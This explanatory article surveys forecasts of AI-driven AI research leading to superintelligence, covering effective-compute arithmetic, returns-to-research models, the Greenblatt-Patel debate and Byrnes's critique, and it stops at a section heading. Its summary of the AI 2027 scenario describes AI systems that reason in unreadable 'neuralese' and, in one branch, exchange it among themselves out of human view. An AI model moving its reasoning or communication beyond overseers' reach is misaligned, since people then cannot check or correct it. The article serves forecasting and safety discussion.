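# AI-invented successors to current AI: fast routes to superintelligence and what they mean for alignment

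## The scenario and its terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the best humans. One forecast has it arriving in two stages. First, companies extend today's methods until their systems match people at most cognitive work, including AI research. Those systems then take over the research and discover learning methods that people have not found, and a successor using those methods becomes superintelligent. Some people who hold this view expect the second stage to take only a year or two. Others doubt that it would go so fast, or that today's methods would get through the first stage.

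### How the scenario runs

Today's leading systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and revised in November, describes the usual recipe for building them. A developer first trains a transformer, the standard network design, to predict an enormous body of human-made data. The developer then fine-tunes the model in rounds, many of which use reinforcement learning, where software rewards successful attempts at a task. Finally, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Fine-tuning used to take a small share of the computing, but over the past year it has begun to match or overtake the first phase. This recipe is the current paradigm, and the scenario starts when some extended version of it produces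 artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most cognitive work.

A company with one AGI soon has many, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include everything the original has in memory, and that copies can pool what they learn in ways human colleagues cannot. The number of copies could grow quickly. Forethought, a research group, estimates that cognitive labour from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, and argues that even at half the rate of improvement, AI systems could overtake all human researchers in their contribution to technology. It expects a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That forecast assumes that training efficiency, the size of training runs and the computing available to run finished models will all keep growing on trend, and it is weaker if these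 trends slow at the same time.

The copies then work as AI researchers. They propose changes to network designs and training procedures, write the code, run experiments on the company's chips and keep what works. At some point one change, or several together, makes the next system different enough that it no longer belongs to the same family as the copies. The company trains that system, which is better at AI research than the copies that designed it, so the next round goes faster.

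People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, in either a strict or a loose sense. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Genewein and colleagues also count weaker loops, in which AI tools speed up human researchers, and consider those already under way.

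### Two other routes

Superintelligence could also come from companies scaling present methods all the way up, without AI systems inventing anything fundamental. Genewein and colleagues make a theoretical case for this route using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that earns the highest possible average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and one can view training a large network on ever broader data as such an approximation. They conclude that the present paradigm may reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. A more practical argument is that millions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, might already count as superintelligence. An argument against this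 route is that adding brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, where the large gains came from searching more cleverly.

On the other alternative route, human researchers find the new paradigm first. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares leave open whether large language models (LLMs, networks that learn chiefly by predicting text) can reach superintelligence, but add that other approaches may reach it soon even if LLMs do not. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, argues that superintelligence needs a brain-like learning algorithm.

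The route affects how much warning and practice people get. If scaling suffices, the dangerous systems are larger versions of systems that engineers have studied for years. If humans find the new paradigm first, the first AGI may already be an unfamiliar kind of system. The two-stage scenario falls in between, because people can study and use familiar systems of roughly human ability, perhaps briefly, before something different replaces them.

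### How capable is "general" and how capable is "super"?

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Meeting that definition is not enough for the scenario, because the median human cannot do AI research. But they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. The second stage requires a system that is strong at research, even if it is weak in other areas.

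They set the bar for superintelligence (ASI) much higher than the best individual. A superintelligent system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts to 2010 technology because with later technology they might first build a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. Other writers use the word for any AI that is better than people at nearly everything, so two forecasts of "superintelligence" can concern quite different systems.

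Between AGI and this higher bar Genewein and colleagues see four pathways.

| Pathway | What happens | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Companies add computing, data and model size | How added scale turns into added ability |
| Paradigm shift | Researchers, human or artificial, find new architectures or learning procedures | The discovery itself, and whatever obstacles the new methods bring |
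| Groups of agents | Many AGIs divide up work and together outperform any single member | How large groups of AI systems behave |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | Growth could explode, taper off or do anything in between |

The pathways can run in parallel and reinforce one another, and the two-stage scenario uses all of them. Scaling takes present methods to AGI. A large group of agents then does the research, using the results to improve further research, and this leads to a paradigm shift. Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from, which is one reason forecasts of the second stage differ so much. Genewein and colleagues also list frictions that could slow any of the pathways, from scarce data to deliberate regulation.

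### The arithmetic of effective compute

AI improves when developers use more computing, and when they use it better. Algorithmic progress is the second of these: a better method reaches the same performance with less computing. Effective compute combines the two, as physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending on computing grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

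1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10, so that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

Hardware and spending alone would multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year. Both depend on factories, power stations and investors, which a population of AI researchers in a data centre can't speed up very much. But they can work directly on algorithmic progress, the factor of 3. If they doubled its pace, one year would bring two years' gains, 3 × 3 = 9, and effective compute would grow by a factor of almost 34, with chips and spending growing as before. This is the arithmetic behind the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving software, without needing more chips.

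The measure suits gradual improvement better than sudden change. A new method is rated by how much computing the old one would need to do equally well. If the new method can do something the old one cannot do at any scale, no multiplier describes the gain. Genewein and colleagues mention this possibility when they suggest that a shift might overcome basic limits on what current architectures can compute.

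### Evolution or shift?

A paradigm shift is a change of architecture or learning procedure too large to count as an extension of the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues describe the general case as completely new architectures and optimisation procedures. Their more concrete candidates include hardware that imitates the spiking of biological neurons, explicit models of the world inside the system, and training that starts with reinforcement learning instead of prediction. They expect any such shift to happen after progress with current methods has plateaued.

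Evolutions are smaller changes. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of working memory, near-unlimited context (the amount of material a model can take into account at once), continual learning (which lets a system keep learning after its release), and training that makes agents more dependable in changing environments. These count as evolutions because a large community of researchers is already pursuing them with frontier models. That test is partly sociological, and it leaves doubtful cases. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba as an evolution, for example, but it replaces the transformer's central mechanism with one that needs less computation, and one could fairly call it a new architecture.

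The boundary between an evolution and a new paradigm matters because, in their account, there is fairly broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI without some of the evolutions. Someone who predicts "AGI from existing methods" therefore normally means existing methods plus memory, continual learning and whatever else the laboratories are now trying to add. Few people would defend the prediction if it meant frozen weights and nothing new. Two people who agree on every technical point can still seem to disagree if one counts continual learning as an evolution and the other calls it a new paradigm.

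An evolution can also matter a great deal for safety. A developer who tests a model with frozen weights knows that users will get the same weights. With continual learning, the weights can change after testing, even if the rest of the system is familiar.

### Good in 1965, Christiano in 2016

The idea that machines might design better machines is older than any of these methods. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the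 paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity. Good was hopeful, and opened by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Researchers now treat Good's condition as a field of study in its own right. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour what its developers or users intend. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) divided the problem into two technical obstacles, specifying the right objective and avoiding harmful side effects when the specified objective does not quite match the intention. Oversight means the human and automated checks by which people notice and correct what a system does. It can catch failures of alignment if the overseers understand what they are looking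 at.

Good did not say how anyone would build the first machine. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described one possibility, which he called prosaic AGI. People would build it by extending known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this above 10 per cent and argued that it deserved the most attention from alignment researchers. He reasoned that if the ingredients of AGI are already known, researchers can start on the safety problem at once, and waiting for the finished system would teach them little that they need. He also thought that nobody yet knew how to align such a system. In the first stage of the scenario, people build Christiano's prosaic AGI. In the second, that AGI carries out the intelligence explosion that Good described.

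### Timelines

A timeline is an estimate of how long AI will take to reach some milestone. Someone with short timelines expects the important milestones within a few years. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in his blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* that people often have different milestones in mind, from an AI that can take over AI research to the point when human decisions stop making a difference.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what a company or an employer would do. With an Automated Coder, a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work. Of these milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher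 most closely matches the end of the first stage.

The group's forecasts moved a good deal earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made the dates only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Until then, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher had been about 2030. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

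The biggest reason for the change was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's Claude models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

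This evidence is serious but hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public index. The evidence is also more about speed than invention. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that METR concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

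Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), expects slower progress and rejects the curves behind such dates. He argues from data from inside OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in messy real work than in benchmarks. He says the length of task that AI completes with 80 per cent success at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the fast forecasts implied, and that the gap is widening.

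Past results favour forecasters who expected faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. But these 18 months all belong to the first stage, and nobody has a track record of forecasting the second because no AI system has yet produced a new paradigm.

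This scenario raises the questions of how likely the second stage is, how fast it would run once AI systems can do the research, and whether safety work on first-stage systems would carry over to a successor that learns differently. In 2016, Christiano thought much of that work would carry over, because any AGI was likely to share techniques, and therefore problems, with prosaic AGI. Genewein and colleagues are less sure that anyone can predict that far ahead, and call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous".

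## The case that many discoveries add up to superintelligence

Many people who expect a fast second stage think that automated researchers will make a large number of ordinary improvements to training methods, data and network designs, much faster than people do now, and that together these will produce superintelligence. Their forecast does not rely on one great discovery. A forecast that did would be hard to defend, because nobody can say what the discovery will be or when it will come.

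Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, defended this view in August 2026 in a long debate with Dwarkesh Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel had long been sceptical and kept some doubts, but he wrote in his introduction that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case that such a speed-up is plausible.

### Training AI to do AI research

Reinforcement learning works best where software can check the result, and Greenblatt argues that this is true of much AI research. For example, a developer can ask an AI to train a small language model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, on eight chips, and reward the AI for reaching a set level of performance sooner than before. Other tasks could be building an image classifier or a video generator, or turning a given idea for an algorithm into working code. The developer could also hide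 a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward the AI for finding it. These tasks run in a closed environment, need little computing power and produce a score. Greenblatt presumes that companies already train on some of them, and sees nothing to stop them from adding more.

The skill then has to carry over from small models to large ones. Greenblatt would combine full training runs at the size of GPT-2, short fine-tuning runs on a far larger model, and a few experiments at the frontier. The AI's everyday research would supply more training material, since a developer often learns afterwards whether a method the AI proposed worked. In Patel's hypothetical example of the cycle, training GPT-7.5 on about a hundred kinds of research task turns it into GPT-8, a much better researcher, which then helps to build GPT-9.

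Both men were encouraged by mathematics, where AI systems trained on checkable problems have recently produced new results. Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to train AI on, because an engineer who wants to make a training run twice as fast can see when she is halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close an unfinished proof is to success.

Greenblatt says that improvements in machine learning usually add or multiply and seldom interfere with one another, though this depends on the details. If ten modest changes each cut the computing needed for a training run by a fifth, and their effects multiply, the run needs 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of the original computing.

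### Does machine learning need deep ideas?

Patel doubted that training on small, scored tasks would produce new ways of thinking. In mathematics, he said, AI had settled specific questions, for example by finding a counterexample to a conjecture, but it had not invented anything like group theory or topology. His example of such an invention in machine learning was scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training compute. They made later models better, but a system trained only to speed up small training runs has little reason to come up with them.

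Greenblatt answered that the founding of group theory was among the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI systems already do much smaller things of the same sort, such as finding a new construction or an unfamiliar way to look at a problem. He sees these achievements as points on a continuum and expects AI to keep moving along it. He also thinks machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics. The deepest ideas in mathematics take a long time to understand, whereas scaling laws can be explained very quickly. He thinks progress in machine learning depends much more on complicated infrastructure and a feel for which experiments are worth running.

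Greenblatt supported this with the history of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He believes that researchers could probably have used this method on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and got fairly interesting results in mathematics. He thinks the main reason they didn't is that success depended on getting many small technical details right at once.

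Patel pointed out that plenty of researchers were trying to make models reason in 2022, but the method worked only once companies had vastly more chips. He asked why progress had not been faster if skilled labour was the bottleneck. Greenblatt granted that computing power helps a great deal, because a team that can run many large experiments can succeed despite bugs and badly chosen settings, but he maintained that a huge increase in skilled labour would help too.

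The argument is weak here, because the history of reasoning models fits his explanation no better than it fits the explanation that researchers were waiting for chips. If plentiful computing can make up for poor implementation, excellent implementation can presumably make up for some shortage of computing, but the example doesn't show how much. Patel also suggested that the easy ideas will have been found by 2030, after which machine learning may resemble the frontier of mathematics. Greenblatt conceded that this could be right.

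Greenblatt finds the choice of large experiments the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company gets only a few attempts at its biggest training runs. An AI that has practised on a million small tasks could still be poor at choosing them. Companies can make this easier by getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, or by training smaller models more often. Greenblatt thinks they have already moved somewhat towards smaller, more frequent runs. The price users pay for a leading model's output has not risen since GPT-4 as one might expect after more than three years of supposed scaling. He thinks this is partly because developers gave up some size for faster rounds of research, and partly because some large training runs, such as GPT-4.5, disappointed. Cheaper chips would also hold prices down, so prices are only weak evidence.

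He thinks today's systems are about as good at machine-learning research as a mediocre human researcher, which he says is not very useful because mediocre researchers contribute little. He expects the systems' judgement to keep improving, and training on small tasks to transfer to real research well but not amazingly well.

### Five years of progress in one

Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of AI research is around 2030 or 2031. After that, his median estimate is that a single year would bring four or five years of AI progress at the recent pace. His median date for systems that beat people at every job, including jobs the systems must learn from scratch, is around 2033, although he thinks they would probably arrive within a year after AI research is fully automated. These estimates are consistent because the median dates of two events can be further apart than the typical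 gap between them.

To show the size of the jump, he noted that a little over three years separated GPT-4 from Mythos 5, and that five years is closer to the gap between GPT-3 and Mythos 5. That comparison led to the question of whether a company with automated AI research, but only the computing of GPT-3's day, could have built a model as good as Mythos within a year. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and Greenblatt estimates that Mythos took somewhat more than a thousand times as many. The company's automated researchers would have had to rediscover everything that people have learned since GPT-3, and then find enough further improvements to make up for having roughly a thousandth of the computing.

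Part of this can be tested today by training a model with current methods on GPT-3's computing budget. Greenblatt estimates that such a model would be somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best models of three years ago. If so, six or seven years of better methods alone have raised what that budget can produce from GPT-3's level to above GPT-4's, but not nearly to Mythos's. He concludes that matching five years of overall progress with no growth in computing would take roughly eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

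That figure depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year before rounding, which would come to about 180,000-fold over five years. Algorithms alone, improving threefold a year, would take 11 years to achieve that. Greenblatt's lower figure implies that algorithms have contributed more to past progress than those factors suggest, and he says that most progress has come from some mix of algorithms and data.

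In February 2025, Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, that AI able to largely automate AI research had about a 25 per cent chance of existing within four years and about 50 per cent within eight. That put his median in early 2033. It has since moved two or three years closer, even though the 2026 question, about full automation, is slightly more demanding. The jump he expects seems to have shrunk. In 2025 his median for the first year after full automation was five to six orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or a 100,000-fold to million-fold gain. By comparison, eight years of progress at threefold a year is 3^8, or about 6,600-fold. The conversion is rough, because Greenblatt may have a different yearly rate in mind, but the gap is large.

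He was also very uncertain in 2025. An automated company might have the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers working 50 times faster than people, but in his 25th-percentile case progress would be barely faster than before, most likely because the researchers would be waiting for the same chips. He guessed that OpenAI was then using about half its computing for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter to serve customers. An automated company might instead use a fifth to run its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, with almost nothing left for customers.

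### From AI research to everything else

An AI that is superb at AI research might not be superb at anything else. Patel asked how a system could learn to outmanoeuvre a politician like Lyndon Johnson, or to improve the chipmaker TSMC's processes, when nobody can turn a Senate career or a chip factory into a scored exercise. He believes data from human experts has driven much of the recent progress in AI, and doubts that automated researchers could replace it.

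Greenblatt expects the systems to learn such jobs by doing them. Developers would train them in many environments where success depends on understanding an unfamiliar situation quickly and learning from mistakes. A system with that skill would arrive at TSMC knowing little about the work and learn it there, much as current models use the material their users give them. He sees early signs of this in programming. Given a large, unfamiliar codebase, a current model may learn in an hour what would take a person a few weeks, but its understanding then levels off below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Models from a couple of years earlier could perhaps learn what a person would in a day.

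Patel accepted the trend in programming but questioned whether it extends to persuading a president or running Google, and both treated this as an empirical question. Greenblatt's fallback argument was that even if the systems stayed poor at politics, AIs that were excellent at designing chips, factories, robots and better AIs could transform the world through technology. Patel compared them to visitors who bring steamships and machine guns to the eighteenth century and don't need to be good at British politics. Such systems might not meet the broader definitions of superintelligence, yet people might still be unable to follow most of what was being built.

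### When research feeds on itself

Greenblatt's figure of four or five years is an overall judgement. Eth and Davidson (2025) model the mechanism behind it in the Forethought paper *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They ask what would happen if a company automated all of its AI research and then never received another chip. They acknowledge that the restriction is artificial, but it isolates what software could do alone.

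The company would start with a large workforce of AI copies. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the chips used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. Early systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better algorithms would then reduce the computing needed. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software currently doubles about every six months, and guess that automation might shorten this to a month or two.

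Whether progress then accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each further gain is harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose that each doubling requires only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. The times keep shrinking so quickly that efficiency in the example becomes infinite after eight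 months, though real progress would reach physical limits before then.

The number that decides between these outcomes is r, the returns to research: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. Turned round, one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. When AIs do the research, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so the time needed grows by only half that factor:

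time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r = 1, every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, which is Eth and Davidson's condition for a software intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more. The table compares these cases over ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, assuming the first takes three months.

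| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 128 years | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 11 days | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

An explosion in this model starts slowly. At r = 1.5, the first three doublings take more than seven of the 13 months and improve efficiency only eightfold. The other seven doublings take less than six months and improve it another 128-fold.

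Greenblatt's eight years of algorithmic progress, at threefold a year, come to almost 13 doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, the model reaches that total in just under 14 months at r = 1.5, which is not far from his single year. At r = 0.8 it takes more than ten years. That is longer than the eight years needed at the present trend, because the present trend draws on a growing supply of chips and the model assumes no such growth. If the first doubling takes one month instead of three, all the times in the table fall to a third.

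For the same reason, progress can still be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Progress then slows, with later doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they think is roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. This improvement would also happen when AI systems were already able to do all AI research.

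### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates AI research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson report its median estimate as 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Preliminary work at Epoch suggested that the value for language models was at least as high. Central estimates for neighbouring fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logical puzzle.

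Eth and Davidson also give a cruder estimate of r for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28 per cent a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of around 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

These numbers leave out some of the gains from software. The image-recognition data measure the compute needed for training, and improvements there multiply with those made after training, such as better fine-tuning or methods that make a finished model run faster. The data also leave out new abilities, since they track only reductions in the compute needed to reach an old level of performance. Eth and Davidson think each omission could as much as double r, and they settle on a range of about 1 to 4.

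They then cut this range in half, to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical data come from decades when researchers had more computing power every year. Researchers need chips to run experiments. New hardware also let them develop algorithms for scales at which nobody had worked before, which may have made some of the discoveries easy. If the stock of chips stopped growing, easy discoveries of that kind would run out.

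The final range extends above and below the threshold by the same factor, and the table shows that a thousandfold gain would take ten months at one end and 256 years at the other. The adjustments, which are guesses, affect this range more than the measurements do. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way. Their estimates give good reason to reject the claim that diminishing returns must stop a software explosion, but they fall well short of showing that one will happen.

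The value of r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that fixed hardware allows, so an explosion could start and then die down. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above human level. They expect that training the first automated researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which would leave plenty of room for more efficient learning. They also infer that an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon, because r will have had less time to decline.

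Training time could also slow progress, since a large training run takes months and must finish before the next generation of AI researchers can start work. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a company can make its next training run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain to use for a larger model. If every run is shorter than the last, training time delays an intelligence explosion but doesn't prevent it.

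### AI 2027

The most detailed account of how this might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025 as their best guess at the future. They based it on trend extrapolation, war games and expert advice, and made it as concrete as they could because predictions about AI are often too vague to check.

*AI 2027* follows an invented American company called OpenBrain. Early in the story, OpenBrain has trained a model with 10^27 arithmetic operations and is building data centres that will allow 10^28, a thousand times the computing behind GPT-4. The company concentrates on building AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of its rivals at home and in China. For the rest of the story, OpenBrain uses its best systems for its own research, and each one helps to make the next.

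According to Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, in January 2027 OpenBrain has a system named Agent-2 that it trains continuously and that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. In March the company's AI researchers make two further advances. One, "neuralese" recurrence and memory, lets a model pass its own internal numbers from one step of thought to the next, where present models mostly have to put their reasoning into words. The numbers carry much more information than words, so the model can reason at greater length and in more detail, but people can no longer read its reasoning. The other is iterated distillation and amplification. A company gives a model extra time, or many copies of itself, to produce better answers than it could produce quickly, then trains a new model to give answers of that quality straight away, and repeats the process with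 the new model.

These advances lead to Agent-3. According to the summary on *AI 2027*'s Effective Altruism Forum page, by the middle of 2027 OpenBrain has automated most of its research and made it ten times faster. The next system, Agent-4, is a superhuman AI researcher. AI approaches human learning efficiency only around this point in the scenario. Thousands of copies of Agent-3, all expert in neuroscience and machine learning, narrow the gap until an AI system needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a human brain. In this scenario, AI systems that are superb engineers but mediocre learners are enough to start the research explosion, which then produces the efficient learning that some critics consider a precondition for superintelligence.

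Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the scenario's intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. In the branch that ends badly, the AIs stop reasoning in English and exchange neuralese directly with one another.

The scenario is almost certainly wrong in its details, but its early stages can now be compared with an estimate of real progress. On Genewein and colleagues' yearly factors, tripling algorithmic progress while hardware and spending stay on trend would make effective compute grow about 1.9 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress at Anthropic in October 2026, three months before Agent-2 triples algorithmic progress in the scenario. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and the Anthropic estimate rests on heavily redacted evidence. Still, the speed-up looks roughly on schedule, and Lifland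 and colleagues' November forecast puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the year Agent-4 appears in the scenario. The scenario's breakthroughs of March 2027 are harder to judge, because a company can reach a 1.7-fold speed-up with AI that writes code and runs experiments, whereas the scenario's tenfold speed-up follows from inventions that AI systems make largely by themselves.

### No single paradigm shift

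None of this depends on a single new idea replacing the present way of building AI. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument assumes no sudden jumps in ability, only ordinary improvements that feed back into research. Their definition of "software" includes network designs and training algorithms, as well as data, prompts and the programs that connect a model to its tools. Greenblatt doesn't commit to a particular method either. He describes systems that learn a job as they do it, and says the most prosaic version would be a scaled-up form of what models do today, though the mechanism could be different.

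A paradigm shift could still happen along the way. Eth and Davidson suggest that if chips became scarce enough, a large population of AI researchers might abandon machine learning, with its expensive training runs, and design intelligent systems explicitly, as programmers tried to do in the early decades of AI. In their account, this shift would be a way around the chip shortage, and the intelligence explosion might well happen without it.

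Many small changes can together also blur the line between an evolution and a shift. Genewein and colleagues class continuous training and added memory as evolutions, and *AI 2027* gets from Agent-2 to Agent-4 mainly through additions like these. After enough of them, the system may have little in common with a language model of 2026, even though engineers could not identify the change that made it a different kind of machine. There would then be no obvious point at which to stop and ask whether the old safety tests still applied.

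The view does require that more efficient versions of current systems can eventually do everything that superintelligence involves. Otherwise, even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would not be enough. Someone can accept an r of 2 and still reject the conclusion if they believe that language models lack a kind of learning that no amount of improvement will give them.

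## The case that superintelligence needs a different learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who works from theories of how the brain learns, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast leap to superintelligence.) He expects that once somebody finds an algorithm that has this core, superintelligence will need little computing power and little further research. He guesses that more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree and treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, though many of them would admit that the methods might change.

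### What he thinks language models lack

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI systems were nowhere near able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People can do such things without outside help. One reader objected that very few people could pass this test. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an example of how much room for improvement remains beyond present AI, not as a definition of AGI.

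He uses "LLM" broadly, to mean models that predict text plus everything developers add to them, including images, tools and reinforcement learning. He thinks no such addition will be enough, but he doesn't expect progress to stop. In June 2026 he compared language models to chess engines, which will never take over the world even though they get much stronger with every release.

Byrnes's reason is that language models get nearly all their power from imitation. A model that learns to predict human writing quickly picks up what people know, but it is unclear how to make it much better after that. People learn differently. They notice when they don't understand a remark, whereas a language model in training learns to produce the same remark in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He doubts that a language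 model would do so if its training data contained no grammar.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes disputes that reinforcement learning solves this, even though it rewards a model for solving problems instead of copying people. One reader was most persuaded by the point about how much information each method gives the model. A model that imitates text gets a correction at every word, whereas a model that practises on a mathematics problem may write thousands of words and learn only whether the answer was right. Practice therefore takes far more text to teach a model anything new. Reinforcement learning may then mostly teach the model when to use reasoning habits it has already copied.

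This is the least supported part of Byrnes's case. He declined to argue for it in *Foom & Doom 1*, and said in 2026 that he had never published a full argument and didn't plan to. The recent mathematical results that encouraged Greenblatt and Patel also suggest that training on checkable problems can take a model beyond what people have written down. But software can't check a business plan the way it can check a proof, so these results don't refute his example of the company.

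### The cortex as an existence proof

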